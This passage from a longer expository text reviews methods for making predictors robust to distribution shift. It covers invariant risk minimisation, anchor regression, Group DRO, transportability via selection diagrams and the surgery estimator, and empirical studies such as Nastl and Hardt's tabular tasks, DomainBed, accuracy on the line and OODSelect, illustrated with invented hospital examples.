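Even the original constraint has a different problem, which is that unstable cues can combine into a predictor that looks stable. Suppose that two hospitals each record two unstable cues, P and Q. In hospital 1, P = 2Y + noise and Q = Y + noise. In hospital 2, the coefficients are reversed. Then P + Q equals 3Y + noise in both hospitals, and it looks stable if Y and the noise have the same distributions in both. A third hospital where both coefficients are 1 would reveal the instability, because P + Q would equal 2Y + noise there.

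*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, in its linear model, IRM finds the invariant predictor if there are more training domains than unstable features. With fewer domains, IRM relies on unstable features, and a rule that uses only those features can have a lower training error than the best invariant predictor. In the nonlinear case, IRM fails unless the training domains nearly cover all the domains in which people might use the model. If they do, ERM would do about as well.

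The guarantee that Arjovsky and colleagues prove also requires many domains. For d features and a linear representation of rank r, it needs more than d − r + d/r suitably varied domains, which means more than 100 when d = 100 and r = 10. They call this requirement pessimistic because their method succeeded with two domains. But *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* requires more domains than unstable cues, and Colored MNIST has only one such cue, so two domains are enough. Chest X-rays could contain far more unstable cues than the number of hospitals a developer has data from.

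Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, argue that the variety of domains matters more than their number. They measure variety by a separation s, roughly how far the unstable features move between domains for cases with the same stable features. If s is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the stable features. In a linear model with Gaussian data, where the shifts depend on the label, the number of examples needed per domain is proportional to

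k(d − k) / (E · s²),

where k of the d dimensions are stable and E is the number of domains. Doubling the number of domains halves the required sample, while doubling the separation quarters it.

Many domains are still necessary, because the formula assumes that they differ along every unstable dimension. E domains can differ along at most E − 1 dimensions, so E has to exceed the number of unstable dimensions, as in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. The variety of the domains matters more than their number only once E is that large.

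Zhou and colleagues also ask whether a computer could find the stable features in a reasonable time when the data identify them. They construct problems, some with only two domains, in which trying every candidate direction works with a moderate sample but takes exponential time. Any fast method for these problems would also solve a pattern-finding problem that they assume is hard. They present this assumption as plausible but do not derive it from better-known ones. The result concerns worst cases, and the unstable cue in their construction is easy to detect because its covariance with the label changes. The difficulty comes from finding the stable signal among many irrelevant features, which would be just as hard without the unstable cue.

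### Between average and worst-case error

Protection against every possible shift is expensive when large shifts are unlikely. In the linear example, suppose that X2 can shift by at most C in either direction. The rule with the lowest worst-case error is

X1 + k(X2 − X1), where k = 1/(1.25 + C²).

| Largest shift C | Weight k on X2 | Worst error, least squares | Worst error, best compromise | Error, causal predictor |
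|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 2.76 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 16.20 | 0.96 | 1 |

The compromise predicts better than the causal predictor for every finite limit, but its advantage shrinks as the limit grows. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the limit, and the actual shift may exceed it. The rule designed for C = 1, for example, has an error of 2.14 if the actual shift is 3. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that a rule designed for one set of interventions does at least as well as the causal function in the worst case if the real interventions belong to that set, but can do worse if they do not.

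*Anchor regression* makes this kind of compromise for linear models. An anchor is a recorded variable, such as the hospital or the year, that affects the other variables but isn't affected by them. The method adds a penalty for prediction errors that are predictable from the anchor. A heavier penalty protects against larger shifts of the kind the anchor causes.

Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, drop the requirement for an anchor, and their guarantee does not assume that a linear causal model produced the data. Their method compares two training domains and gives each linear rule with weights β the score

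½ R₊(β) + ½ γ R_Δ⁺(β).

R₊ is the sum of the errors in the two domains. R_Δ⁺ penalises weights that make the rule sensitive to the differences between them. Berarducci and colleagues prove that the score equals the rule's worst error over a set of possible domains, and that this set grows with γ. At γ = 0, the best rule is least squares on the pooled data. In the linear example, with X2 unshifted in one domain and shifted by 1 in the other, γ = 1 gives the table's compromise for C = 1, and γ = 7 gives the one for C = 2. As γ goes to infinity, the weight on X2 goes to zero.

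The rule in that limit is the causal one only under further conditions, including that the average of Y given its direct causes is the same in both domains. The set of possible domains extends only in directions where the two training domains differ, so if X2 had been the same in both, no value of γ would protect against a shift in X2. Berarducci and colleagues choose γ by cross-validation, which can measure the shifts in the available data but not future ones.

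### When someone has labelled the cue

If each training example is labelled for the unstable cue, a developer can train the model specifically for the cases where the cue misleads. In hospital 1, the disease and the scanner mark divide the patients into four groups. The mark rule is right for everyone in the two large groups, where mark and disease agree, and wrong for everyone in the two small ones. The opacity rule is right for 75% of each group. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO) minimises the error of the group with the highest error, so it would choose the opacity rule. *Deep feature reweighting* needs less computation because it retrains only the last layer of a network, using a small dataset with equal numbers from each group.

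Neither method needs a causal graph, because whoever chose the labels has already decided which cue the model should not rely on. Neither method protects against relying on cues that nobody labelled.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared these methods with ones that first use explanations of a model's decisions to find what it relies on. They tested both kinds on images under realistic difficulties, with little data and a very strong cue. The explanation-based methods generally did better. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds edited images to the training data and does not need group labels, was the most consistent. They applied Group DRO to models that had already learned the cue, although developers normally use it from the start of training, so the comparison may understate how well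 it can work.

They found that the need for group labels was a serious obstacle. Labelling by hand is often impractical, and an automatic tool that groups images by the regions behind the model's decisions had trouble with complex features and very small groups. Small groups also made it hard to choose between models. In a validation set of 200 patients from hospital 1, only about 10 would have pneumonia without the scanner mark, so one more error among them would lower that group's accuracy by 10 percentage points.

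## Computing what carries over to a new setting

An invariant predictor can discard useful information, because a relation that changes between two hospitals may still be computable in the new one. For example, the probability of pneumonia given an opacity changes with the prevalence of the disease. But staff who know the new prevalence, and have reason to think that lungs react to infection in the same way at both hospitals, can calculate the new probability using Bayes' rule without collecting new pairs of scans and diagnoses.

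A quantity is *transportable* if the available data and the stated causal assumptions together determine its value in the new domain. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) develops the theory for treatment effects. It covers the case where researchers have run an experiment in one population and want to know the treatment's effect in a second population that they can only observe.

### Selection diagrams

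A *selection diagram* represents the assumptions as a causal graph for both populations, with extra square nodes. A square pointing at a variable means that the variable's mechanism may differ between the populations. Leaving out the square is a stronger assumption, because it means that the mechanism is the same in both. If every variable had a square, the populations might have no mechanism in common, and we could not use the experiment to draw conclusions about the second population.

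*Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) describes the requirements for drawing a causal graph for two populations. The graph must be valid for both, so the variables must occur in the same order in time, and it must include every variable and arrow found in either population. The researcher must also add every cause of the outcome that is distributed differently in the two populations, and every path between population and outcome unless timing or expert knowledge rules it out.

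### Reweighting by age

Suppose that researchers test a treatment x in one city and want its effect on recovery, y, in a second city with a different mix of ages. Let z be a person's age group, and let a star mark the second city. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) · P*(z | do(x)).

The treatment doesn't change anyone's age, so P*(z | do(x)) equals P*(z). The only square in the diagram points at age, so people of the same age respond alike in both cities, and P*(y | do(x), z) equals P(y | do(x), z). Substituting both gives the reweighting formula:

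P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z).

The trial supplies the effect within each age group, and a census of the second city supplies the share of people in each group. Say the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.10 in the young and 0.30 in the old. In the trial city, which is 80% young, the average effect is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14. In the second city, which is 40% young, it is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.22. Researchers can calculate this second average without repeating the trial.

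The formula can fail if z is only correlated with age. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skills, which affect neither the treatment nor the outcome. In an example with invented numbers, all of the old and a quarter of the young in the trial city are skilled readers. Skilled readers then make up 40% of residents, and half of them are old. The average effect among them is 0.20. The other residents are all young, with an effect of 0.10. In the second city, 80% of residents are skilled readers, so reweighting by skill gives 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18.

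That answer is wrong under either of two simple explanations. If the cities have the same age distribution and young people in the second city learn to read well sooner, the effect is still 0.14. If skill at each age is the same and the second city has an older population, 73% of its residents are old and the effect is about 0.25. We cannot distinguish these explanations using a survey of reading skills unless it also records age.

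The *do-calculus*, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x), makes this reasoning systematic. An effect is transportable if the rules can rewrite it so that the squares appear only in terms without a do. Those terms can be estimated by observing the second population, and the rest come from the experiment. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) reports that there is a complete graphical procedure that also produces the formula whenever one exists.

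### When the treatment changes z

Now let z be cholesterol, x a drug that lowers it and y freedom from heart disease. The drug also affects the heart directly, and unrecorded factors influence both who takes it and who falls ill. After the trial, other cholesterol-lowering products come on the market, so the square points at cholesterol. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the right formula is then

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z | x).

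The weights now depend on the treatment. Observational data are enough to estimate them if no hidden factor influences both drug use and cholesterol.

| Invented figures | With the drug | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay healthy if cholesterol is normal | 90% | 85% |
| Stay healthy if cholesterol is high | 70% | 65% |
| Normal cholesterol during the trial | 80% | 10% |
| Normal cholesterol later | 90% | 50% |

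The drug's effect was 0.86 − 0.67 = 0.19 in the trial and is 0.88 − 0.75 = 0.13 later. The age formula would give 0.05 because it assigns the same mix of cholesterol levels to people with and without the drug, which removes the part of the benefit that comes from lowering cholesterol.

### When no formula exists

*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) shows that some graphs have no transport formula. A simple example is a graph with a square on the outcome and a hidden factor that influences both treatment and outcome. The trial cannot show how the outcome arises in the new city, and observational data from that city cannot separate the treatment's effect from the hidden factor's.

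Suppose that half of the people in the new city take the treatment, and that all of them recover and nobody else does. The treatment may cure everyone who takes it, or it may do nothing and the people who take it may be exactly those who would have recovered anyway. Both explanations fit the graph, the trial and the observations, but the effect is 1 under the first and 0 under the second. A larger sample of the same kinds of data would not show which is correct.

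### Removing the unstable mechanism

A developer who builds a predictor often has no data from the places that will use it, and so cannot reweight the training data to match them. In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018) propose the *surgery estimator*, which deletes from the joint distribution the mechanisms that may differ between places and predicts from what remains.

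Their example is a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the data do not record, causes cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, but how readily they do so varies between hospitals. The joint distribution is

P(smoking) · P(cancer | smoking) · P(aspirin | smoking) · P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

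Deleting the prescribing policy, P(aspirin | smoking), and summing over smoking leaves

P(cancer) · P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

Dividing by the total for "cancer" and "no cancer" turns this into a probability. The result is the prediction under do(aspirin), in which aspirin helps interpret the pain but does not count as evidence that the patient smokes. Selecting stable features cannot produce this prediction, because the probability of cancer given pain, aspirin or both changes with the prescribing policy.

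In the invented hospitals, the joint distribution is P(Y) · P(A | Y) · P(S | Y), where A is opacity and S is the portable scanner's mark. Surgery deletes the ward routine, P(S | Y), which leaves the opacity rule, so it has the same effect as dropping the mark. Surgery and dropping the mark give different results if the portable scanner also takes cloudier pictures. Suppose opacity appears on 90% of its scans of sick patients and 60% of its scans of healthy ones, while the ordinary scanner's rates stay at 75% and 25%. Surgery now leaves P(Y) · P(A | Y, S), and an opacity on a portable scan multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 1.5, for a probability of 60%. A model trained in the usual way in hospital 1 would also multiply the odds by 9 for the mark, for a probability of 93%.

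| Agreement of mark with pneumonia | Accuracy, ordinary training in hospital 1 | Accuracy, surgery |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (hospital 1) | 90% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 10% | 10% | 60% |

The surgery rule is the same in every hospital, but its accuracy varies because cloudy pictures lower it more in hospitals where more healthy patients get them.

Surgery can even delete the target's own mechanism, a case in which no choice of features gives a stable predictor. If prevalence may differ in the original example, only P(A | Y) remains. A patient with an opacity then gets a probability of 75% everywhere, as if half of all patients were sick. The correct figure at 10% prevalence is 25%.

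Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that, if the graph is right, their algorithm never returns an unstable predictor, and that it solves every problem feature selection can solve and some that feature selection can't. In simulations of the aspirin example, least squares was more accurate than the surgery estimator close to the training hospitals, but its error grew quickly outside their range, while the surgery estimator's error did not.

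They also predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather. For each of two years, they trained on three seasons and tested on the fourth. They had to guess the graph, and they assumed that the mechanisms behind temperature, humidity and wind differ between seasons. The table summarises the squared errors from the eight tests.

| Method | Average error | Highest error | Tests with lowest error |
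|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 33.9 | 47.7 | 1 (tied) |
| Anchor regression | 33.5 | 46.7 | 5 (one tied) |
| Selecting stable features | 38.3 | 48.2 | 0 |
| Surgery | 34.7 | 54.8 | 3 |

Surgery beat least squares in four tests and lost in four. Its highest error was larger than any other method's, which is disappointing for an approach meant to prevent bad failures. Either the graph or the simple linear models fitted to each mechanism may have been wrong, and the experiment cannot show which.

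### Which changes a method tolerates

Subbaswamy and colleagues later ranked graph-based methods by how precisely they remove an unstable arrow. Feature selection is the least precise, since it may discard stable information along with the unstable. An intervention such as do(aspirin) is more precise, but it removes every arrow into a variable even if only one is unstable. Counterfactual methods are the most precise. They might estimate, for instance, what a scan would have looked like if the hospital had used a different machine.

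The more precise methods guarantee a lower worst-case error, but they require stronger assumptions. For example, an early counterfactual method required every mechanism to be linear. Intervention-based predictors generally do not reach the lowest possible worst-case error. In the framework's semi-synthetic experiments, a lower worst-case error sometimes came with a higher average error.

The framework also distinguishes methods whose users specify the expected shifts from methods that infer them from several datasets. For example, in one hospital's model for predicting death within three years, the time at which a doctor ordered a laboratory test was more predictive than the result for 68% of the tests. A developer who notices this can mark the timing as unstable and get a guarantee against changes in ordering habits. Methods like invariant risk minimisation don't require the developer to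 specify the shifts, but they need data from hospitals with varied habits, and the user can't say which particular changes the resulting model will withstand.

### Bounds when the answer is not determined

Data can narrow the range of possible answers even where no formula exists. In the graph with a square on the outcome, suppose that half of the new city takes the treatment and that 60% of those people recover, compared with 40% of the others. If everyone took it, between 30% and 80% would recover, because nothing is known about how the untreated half would respond. If nobody took it, the range would be 20% to 70%. The treatment could therefore change the recovery rate by anywhere from −40 to +60 percentage points, so the data don't show whether it helps.

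In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) compute bounds of this kind for a predictor's error. They look for the highest error it could have in any new domain compatible with the training data and the selection diagram. In one of their simulated examples, the target has ten causes, an effect Z whose mechanism never changes, and a hidden cause that it shares with an unstable feature W.

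| Features used | Error in training domain 1 | Error in training domain 2 | Error in one new domain | Highest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% | about 90% |
| Ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% | about 20% |
| Z | 3% | 5% | 4% | about 5% |

The predictor based on causes is stable but four times worse than the one based on Z. The theorem that favours predictors based on causes doesn't apply here because it requires that interventions can change every feature in any way.

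To find the predictor with the best worst case, Jalaldoust and colleagues use an iterative method, *causal robust optimisation*.

1. Start with any predictor.
2. Search for the compatible domain in which its error is highest. Neural networks stand in for the mechanisms, and domains that share a mechanism share the network for it.
3. Generate data from that domain and add them to a collection.
4. Retrain the predictor to minimise its highest error over the whole collection, and return to step 2 until the worst case no longer gets worse.

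With enough data and a correct diagram, they prove, this procedure ends arbitrarily close to the lowest worst-case error that any predictor can guarantee.

Jalaldoust and colleagues tested causal robust optimisation on Colored MNIST, using a diagram that lets the mechanism behind colour change. The worst-case error was about 95% for ordinary training, 90% for Group DRO and 65% for invariant risk minimisation. During causal robust optimisation, the search first produced a domain where green went with one label, then a domain where red went with that label. A predictor trained on both had to rely on the digit instead of the colour, and its worst-case error was about 25%, the lowest possible. Jalaldoust and colleagues warn that the comparison is uneven because the other methods could not use the diagram. Anyone who knows that colour is unstable can also convert the images to greyscale, and a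 classifier trained on greyscale images had the same worst-case error. The experiment confirms that the procedure can find the right answer, but doesn't show that it can do so when the answer isn't already obvious.

### Choosing a predictor by the type of shift

In March 2026, Butler and colleagues published a procedure for applying this approach in health care. Developers first decide what the model should predict, which inputs it will use, and where people will use it. They then draw a causal graph that includes the shifts they expect. Next, they check what is feasible, such as whether enough stable features remain and whether privacy rules allow the model to keep learning after deployment. They choose a method that fits these conditions. The framework includes three worked cases.

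| Prediction | What may change | Proposed remedy | What the remedy needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma from photographs | How doctors mark suspicious spots on the skin | Edit the marks out, or train the model to ignore them | A way to detect the marks, or photographs from clinics with different habits |
| Severe dementia within two years | When clinics prescribe donepezil | Use a biomarker and leave out the prescription | A biomarker that predicts well enough alone |
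| Readmission with heart failure | Which patients the hospital admits | Weight each patient by 1 / P(admission given asthma and heart failure) | Records of people whom the hospital did not admit |

In the readmission case, asthma looks protective because asthma and heart failure both lead to admission, the same selection effect as with ear and throat infections at the clinic. The weights undo this by counting patients more heavily if the hospital rarely admits people like them. They cannot correct for kinds of patients the hospital never admits.

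The procedure allows a model to keep some unstable features. If the expected loss from a change in prescribing is small, Butler and colleagues would consider keeping the prescription as a feature, with the stable predictor as a baseline. They reason through the three cases but report no experiments on them, so it is still unknown whether the procedure helps developers build better models.

### Who knows the graph?

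Each of these methods starts from a causal graph, and experts on the same disease may draw different ones. For photographs and text, it is often unclear what the variables would be. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a graph arguably restricts their approach to a narrow class of problems. Even when researchers agree on the graph, they must also know which mechanisms differ between the populations, and Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that this is more demanding than drawing a graph for one population.

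They argue in defence that any transfer of findings relies on such knowledge, whether or not anyone writes it down. They complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private." Prediction also relies on assumptions about what has not changed, even when nobody draws a graph. A team that moves an ordinary model to a new hospital assumes that the features relate to the target in the same way there. A team that instead tests subsets of features across its training hospitals assumes that a relation that is stable in those hospitals will also be stable in the next one.

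This answers the objection that graph-based methods make assumptions while other methods make none. It doesn't show that people can draw graphs accurately enough to benefit from them, and the bicycle experiment gives some reason to doubt that they can. A missing square can lead to serious errors. For example, if the staff of hospital 2 forget that prevalence may differ, they may greatly overestimate the risk for patients with an opacity. But each square added for safety discards information and may leave only a range as wide as −0.4 to 0.6.

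A graph usually implies that certain variables are independent given others, and researchers can find some mistakes in the graph by testing this against data. Such a test could not have distinguished between the two explanations for the second city's skilled readers, but researchers can compute the effect under each. If the treatment is worth its cost at an effect of 0.14, it is also worth it at 0.25, and the city can go ahead without settling which explanation is right.

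## Whether causal features generalise better in practice

The worst-case theorem favours causal features when interventions can change everything except the target's mechanism, and by any amount. In the linear example, the blood test had to shift by about three quarters of its standard deviation before the causal predictor had the lower error. We need data to find out whether real hospitals, states or survey groups differ by that much.

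### Sixteen prediction tasks

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data were tables with columns such as age and occupation, so one could sensibly ask whether each feature causes the target. The data for each task also divided naturally into domains. For predicting income, the domains were regions of the United States, with New England as the new domain.

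Nastl and Hardt drew on published research, government sources and a medical practitioner to sort the features.

- *Causal* features almost certainly affect the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects them.
- *Arguably causal* features include all of those, plus features that the target may also affect and features whose influence is plausible but uncertain.
- *Anti-causal* features are almost certainly effects of the target, and it is hard to argue the reverse.

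The diabetes task has 25 features and uses racial groups as domains. The four causal features are sex, education, marital status and past smoking. The arguably causal set has 17 features, including obesity, diet and exercise. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also make people gain weight. The six anti-causal features are high blood pressure, high cholesterol, coronary heart disease, heart attack, stroke and health insurance, which the cost of treatment encourages people to buy.

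For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, including combinations of decision trees, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. They chose the models' settings by accuracy in the training domains, then tested the models in both those domains and new ones. The main results come from about 42,000 models.

In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in and out of distribution, within the margin of error. The arguably causal set did at least as well as the smaller causal set in every task. The table covers the four tasks that Nastl and Hardt present in most detail. Its last column gives the approximate range of accuracies in their plots, including the accuracy of a rule that gives everybody the same answer.

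| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 | 82.5–83.5% |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 | 95–96% |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 60–80% |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none | 87–89% |

The choice of features mattered a great deal for predicting income but very little for predicting diabetes, where the best and worst models differed by about one percentage point.

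Accuracy with the causal features was lower and generally no more stable between domains. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less when models used all the features than when they used only the causal ones. Accuracy fell less with the causal features only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the more common outcome for every patient. Such a rule can be very stable but useless, and models restricted to causal features essentially followed it in 7 of the 16 tasks.

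### Anti-causal features and causal methods

Five tasks had anti-causal features. Models using only these features did no better in distribution than predicting the same answer for everyone, and in two tasks they did extremely badly out of distribution. Adding these features to the causal ones still improved out-of-distribution accuracy in all five tasks.

A feature that doesn't improve accuracy alone can improve it in combination with another, because a prediction changes only when the probability crosses one half. Suppose 12% of people have diabetes, and obesity and high blood pressure each independently triple the odds. Either sign alone raises the probability to 29%, so the best guess is still "no diabetes". Both together raise it to 55%, so the best guess becomes "diabetes".

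Eight tasks had enough training domains to test methods designed to find invariance, including invariant risk minimisation. None of these methods improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms for identifying causes from data usually returned nothing. Invariant causal prediction returned a cause in one of six tasks. Two older algorithms were run on 14 tasks, and one returned causes in four of them and the other in one. One of these two algorithms listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, but Nastl and Hardt regard weeks worked as a result of unemployment.

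Mistakes in classifying features as causal or non-causal are unlikely to explain the main finding. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time and also tried 500 random subsets of the features in each task. Subsets beat the full set only in ASSISTments, where the model predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly. All the winning subsets left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. That skill is a causal feature, since it clearly affects whether a student answers correctly.

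### Why the theory and the results can both be right

Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theorem, but they conclude that data of this kind rarely meet its assumptions. They also conclude that supporters of causal methods now need to produce real benchmarks where the methods succeed.

The theorem assumes that the features include every direct cause. Five features out of 7,491 can't be all the causes of death in a hospital, so the experiment tests the advice as a developer with incomplete knowledge could follow it. The theorem also assumes that the target's mechanism stays the same, but social scientists often find that it changes. In an example that Nastl and Hardt cite, smaller classes improved learning in Tennessee but did much less in California. The guarantee concerns the worst domain that interventions could produce, while each task tests only the new domains in its data. In simulations,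 Nastl and Hardt found that causal features had the best out-of-distribution accuracy only after a strong shift.

They also suggest why using every feature may be the right policy. They argue that if domains contain the same cases in different proportions, the most accurate rule in one is the most accurate in all. This holds when only the mix of features changes, as in covariate shift, but it can fail when cases with the same features have different outcome rates in different domains. For example, the two invented hospitals contain the same eight combinations of opacity, scanner mark and disease, but the best rule for one can be the worst for the other.

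Nastl and Hardt name two medical problems where causal methods might help. One is the pneumonia data in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death, and the other is predicting deaths in hospital after a hospital changes its record system.

### Ordinary training on image benchmarks

Researchers can't sort pixels into causes and effects, so studies of images compare training methods instead. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite of seven image collections with several domains each. In one collection, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers hid one domain at a time and trained networks on the others, using nine methods and training 45,900 networks in total.

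Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) averaged 67.0% accuracy in the hidden domains. The other eight methods, which included invariant risk minimisation and Group DRO, averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%. ERM also beat the published results for newer methods on four of the collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to larger networks, altered copies of the training images and careful tuning, and say other methods might also gain from these. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) draws the harsher conclusion from DomainBed that most earlier gains came from inconsistent evaluation.

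The result on Colored MNIST was more complicated. In this dataset, colour predicts the label well in two domains, but the correlation is reversed in the third. The scores below are averages over the three domains, each held out in turn.

| Basis for choosing the method's settings | ERM | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| New images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Training domains left out one at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% |
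| Images from the hidden domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

A rule based on shape would score 75% in every domain. ERM's 52.0% is close to the 53.3% (the average of 75%, 75% and 10%) expected from a model that uses colour only when colour is the better cue in training. When the reversed domain is among the training domains, colour is nearly useless overall, so the model learns shape and scores 75%. When the reversed domain is hidden, the model learns colour and scores 10%.

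Invariant risk minimisation did much better only when the researchers chose its settings using labelled images from the hidden domain, which a developer would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid test. The result suggests that the method can find the stable feature, but that accuracy in the training domains does not show which settings will find it.

They also point out that in all seven DomainBed collections except Colored MNIST, the pictures change between domains but the correct label for a given picture probably does not.

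### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted the out-of-distribution accuracy of more than 3,000 models against their in-distribution accuracy, on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On many datasets, the points lay close to a rising straight line, so models that were more accurate in-distribution tended to be more accurate in the new domain too. If the most accurate models had owed their lead to unstable cues, they should have lost it there.

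The line relating models' accuracy on the original data to their accuracy on new data accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested on a later reproduction of it. It accounted for 98.4% among 162 models of satellite images, which were tested on later years and scored on the region where they did worst. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Accuracy still fell on the new data, often substantially, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

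The pattern did not hold on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides, where models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% in accuracy at a new one. It also did not hold for some artificial corruptions of images, such as added random noise.

A model could rely entirely on a shortcut and still show accuracy on the line, as the mark rule does in any new hospital where it remains more accurate than the opacity rule. Many researchers have nevertheless taken this pattern as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare.

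### Whether the benchmarks can expose a shortcut

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on unstable cues, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition, that the cue's correlation with the label must reverse or become weak enough relative to the noise.

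Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that most of the leading datasets they audited still show accuracy on the line, meaning that models that are more accurate under the training conditions also tend to be more accurate under the new ones. They conclude that these datasets are poor tests of whether a model relies on unstable cues, and that ERM's good scores on them are weak evidence that it avoids such cues. They recommend building tests around natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

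Salaudeen and Koyejo showed how much results depend on the choice of domains by adding a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. When colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the new domain, accuracy in the reversed domain remained far below the typical accuracy. When colour was mostly reversed in the new domain too, the gap was much smaller. This is because the added domain changes how well colour predicts the label on average during training. When the reversed domain is held out, the training domains have 90%, 80% and 70% agreement, so colour is right 80% of the time, compared with 75% for shape. If the added domain has 20% agreement instead, colour is right only 63% of the time, and even ordinary training should produce a model that relies on shape.

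This argument works against the claim that a good benchmark score proves a model uses no shortcuts, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why accuracy on the line is so common. If harmful reversals were rare in real use, benchmarks collected from real use would also show accuracy on the line, and they would still count as misspecified under the audit. The satellite images, for example, reflect real changes of time and place, so the absence of a reversal there is some evidence that reversals are uncommon in that kind of work. The evidence is weak because nobody chose the benchmarks to represent the settings where people use models.

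### Searching for subsets where the relation reverses

An average can hide a group of cases on which better models do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect to look for such groups. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which out-of-distribution examples each model classified correctly. The method then searches for a subset of a given size on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their in-distribution accuracy. The table gives the largest subsets they report with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

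| Dataset | Out-of-distribution examples | Size of subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in four photo collections | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wild animals | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in four artistic styles | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

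For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the examples and −0.60 in the subset.

A search through thousands of examples might find a reversal by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues chose the subset with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. The reversal also appeared, at a different strength, when the two groups had different network designs. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. These checks make it unlikely that the reversals arose by chance from the models used in the search.

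However, they do not show that a shortcut is responsible, because wrong labels could have the same effect. If a weak model diagnoses 70% of patients correctly and a strong one 90%, they would score 30% and 10% on X-rays with the wrong yes-or-no label, so the better model would appear worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation near zero among the examples that models most often got wrong. This suggests that OODSelect does more than collect hard cases, but it does not rule out wrong labels within the chosen subsets.

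The size of a subset can also mislead, because adding examples on which all models do equally well barely changes the correlation. Suppose that, out of 10,000 X-rays, better models do worse on 1,000, better on 2,300 and equally well on 6,700. Leaving out the 2,300 reverses the relation in the other 7,700, or 77% of the total, but only 1,000 X-rays are responsible. A co-author, Marzyeh Ghassemi, says in MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of new data. The correlations do not establish this, since even −0.60 describes a tendency across many models and does not show where the best one ranks.

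It is also hard to say what the selected examples have in common. A category of lung-lining conditions was somewhat more common in the chest X-ray subset than in the full set (68% against 61%). The researchers asked AI models to describe what distinguished the subsets of ordinary photographs, but the answers were inconsistent. The researchers tested the subsets on new models but not on new images, so a hospital could not use the results to predict which of its future patients are at risk. Stronger evidence would come from identifying a cue in the subset and editing it, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on COVID-19 scans.

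OODSelect does show that models with higher in-distribution accuracy can have higher out-of-distribution accuracy on a whole test set but lower accuracy on part of it. The abstract in the conference proceedings makes a claim of about this strength, that accuracy on the line can be an artefact of combining different kinds of example.

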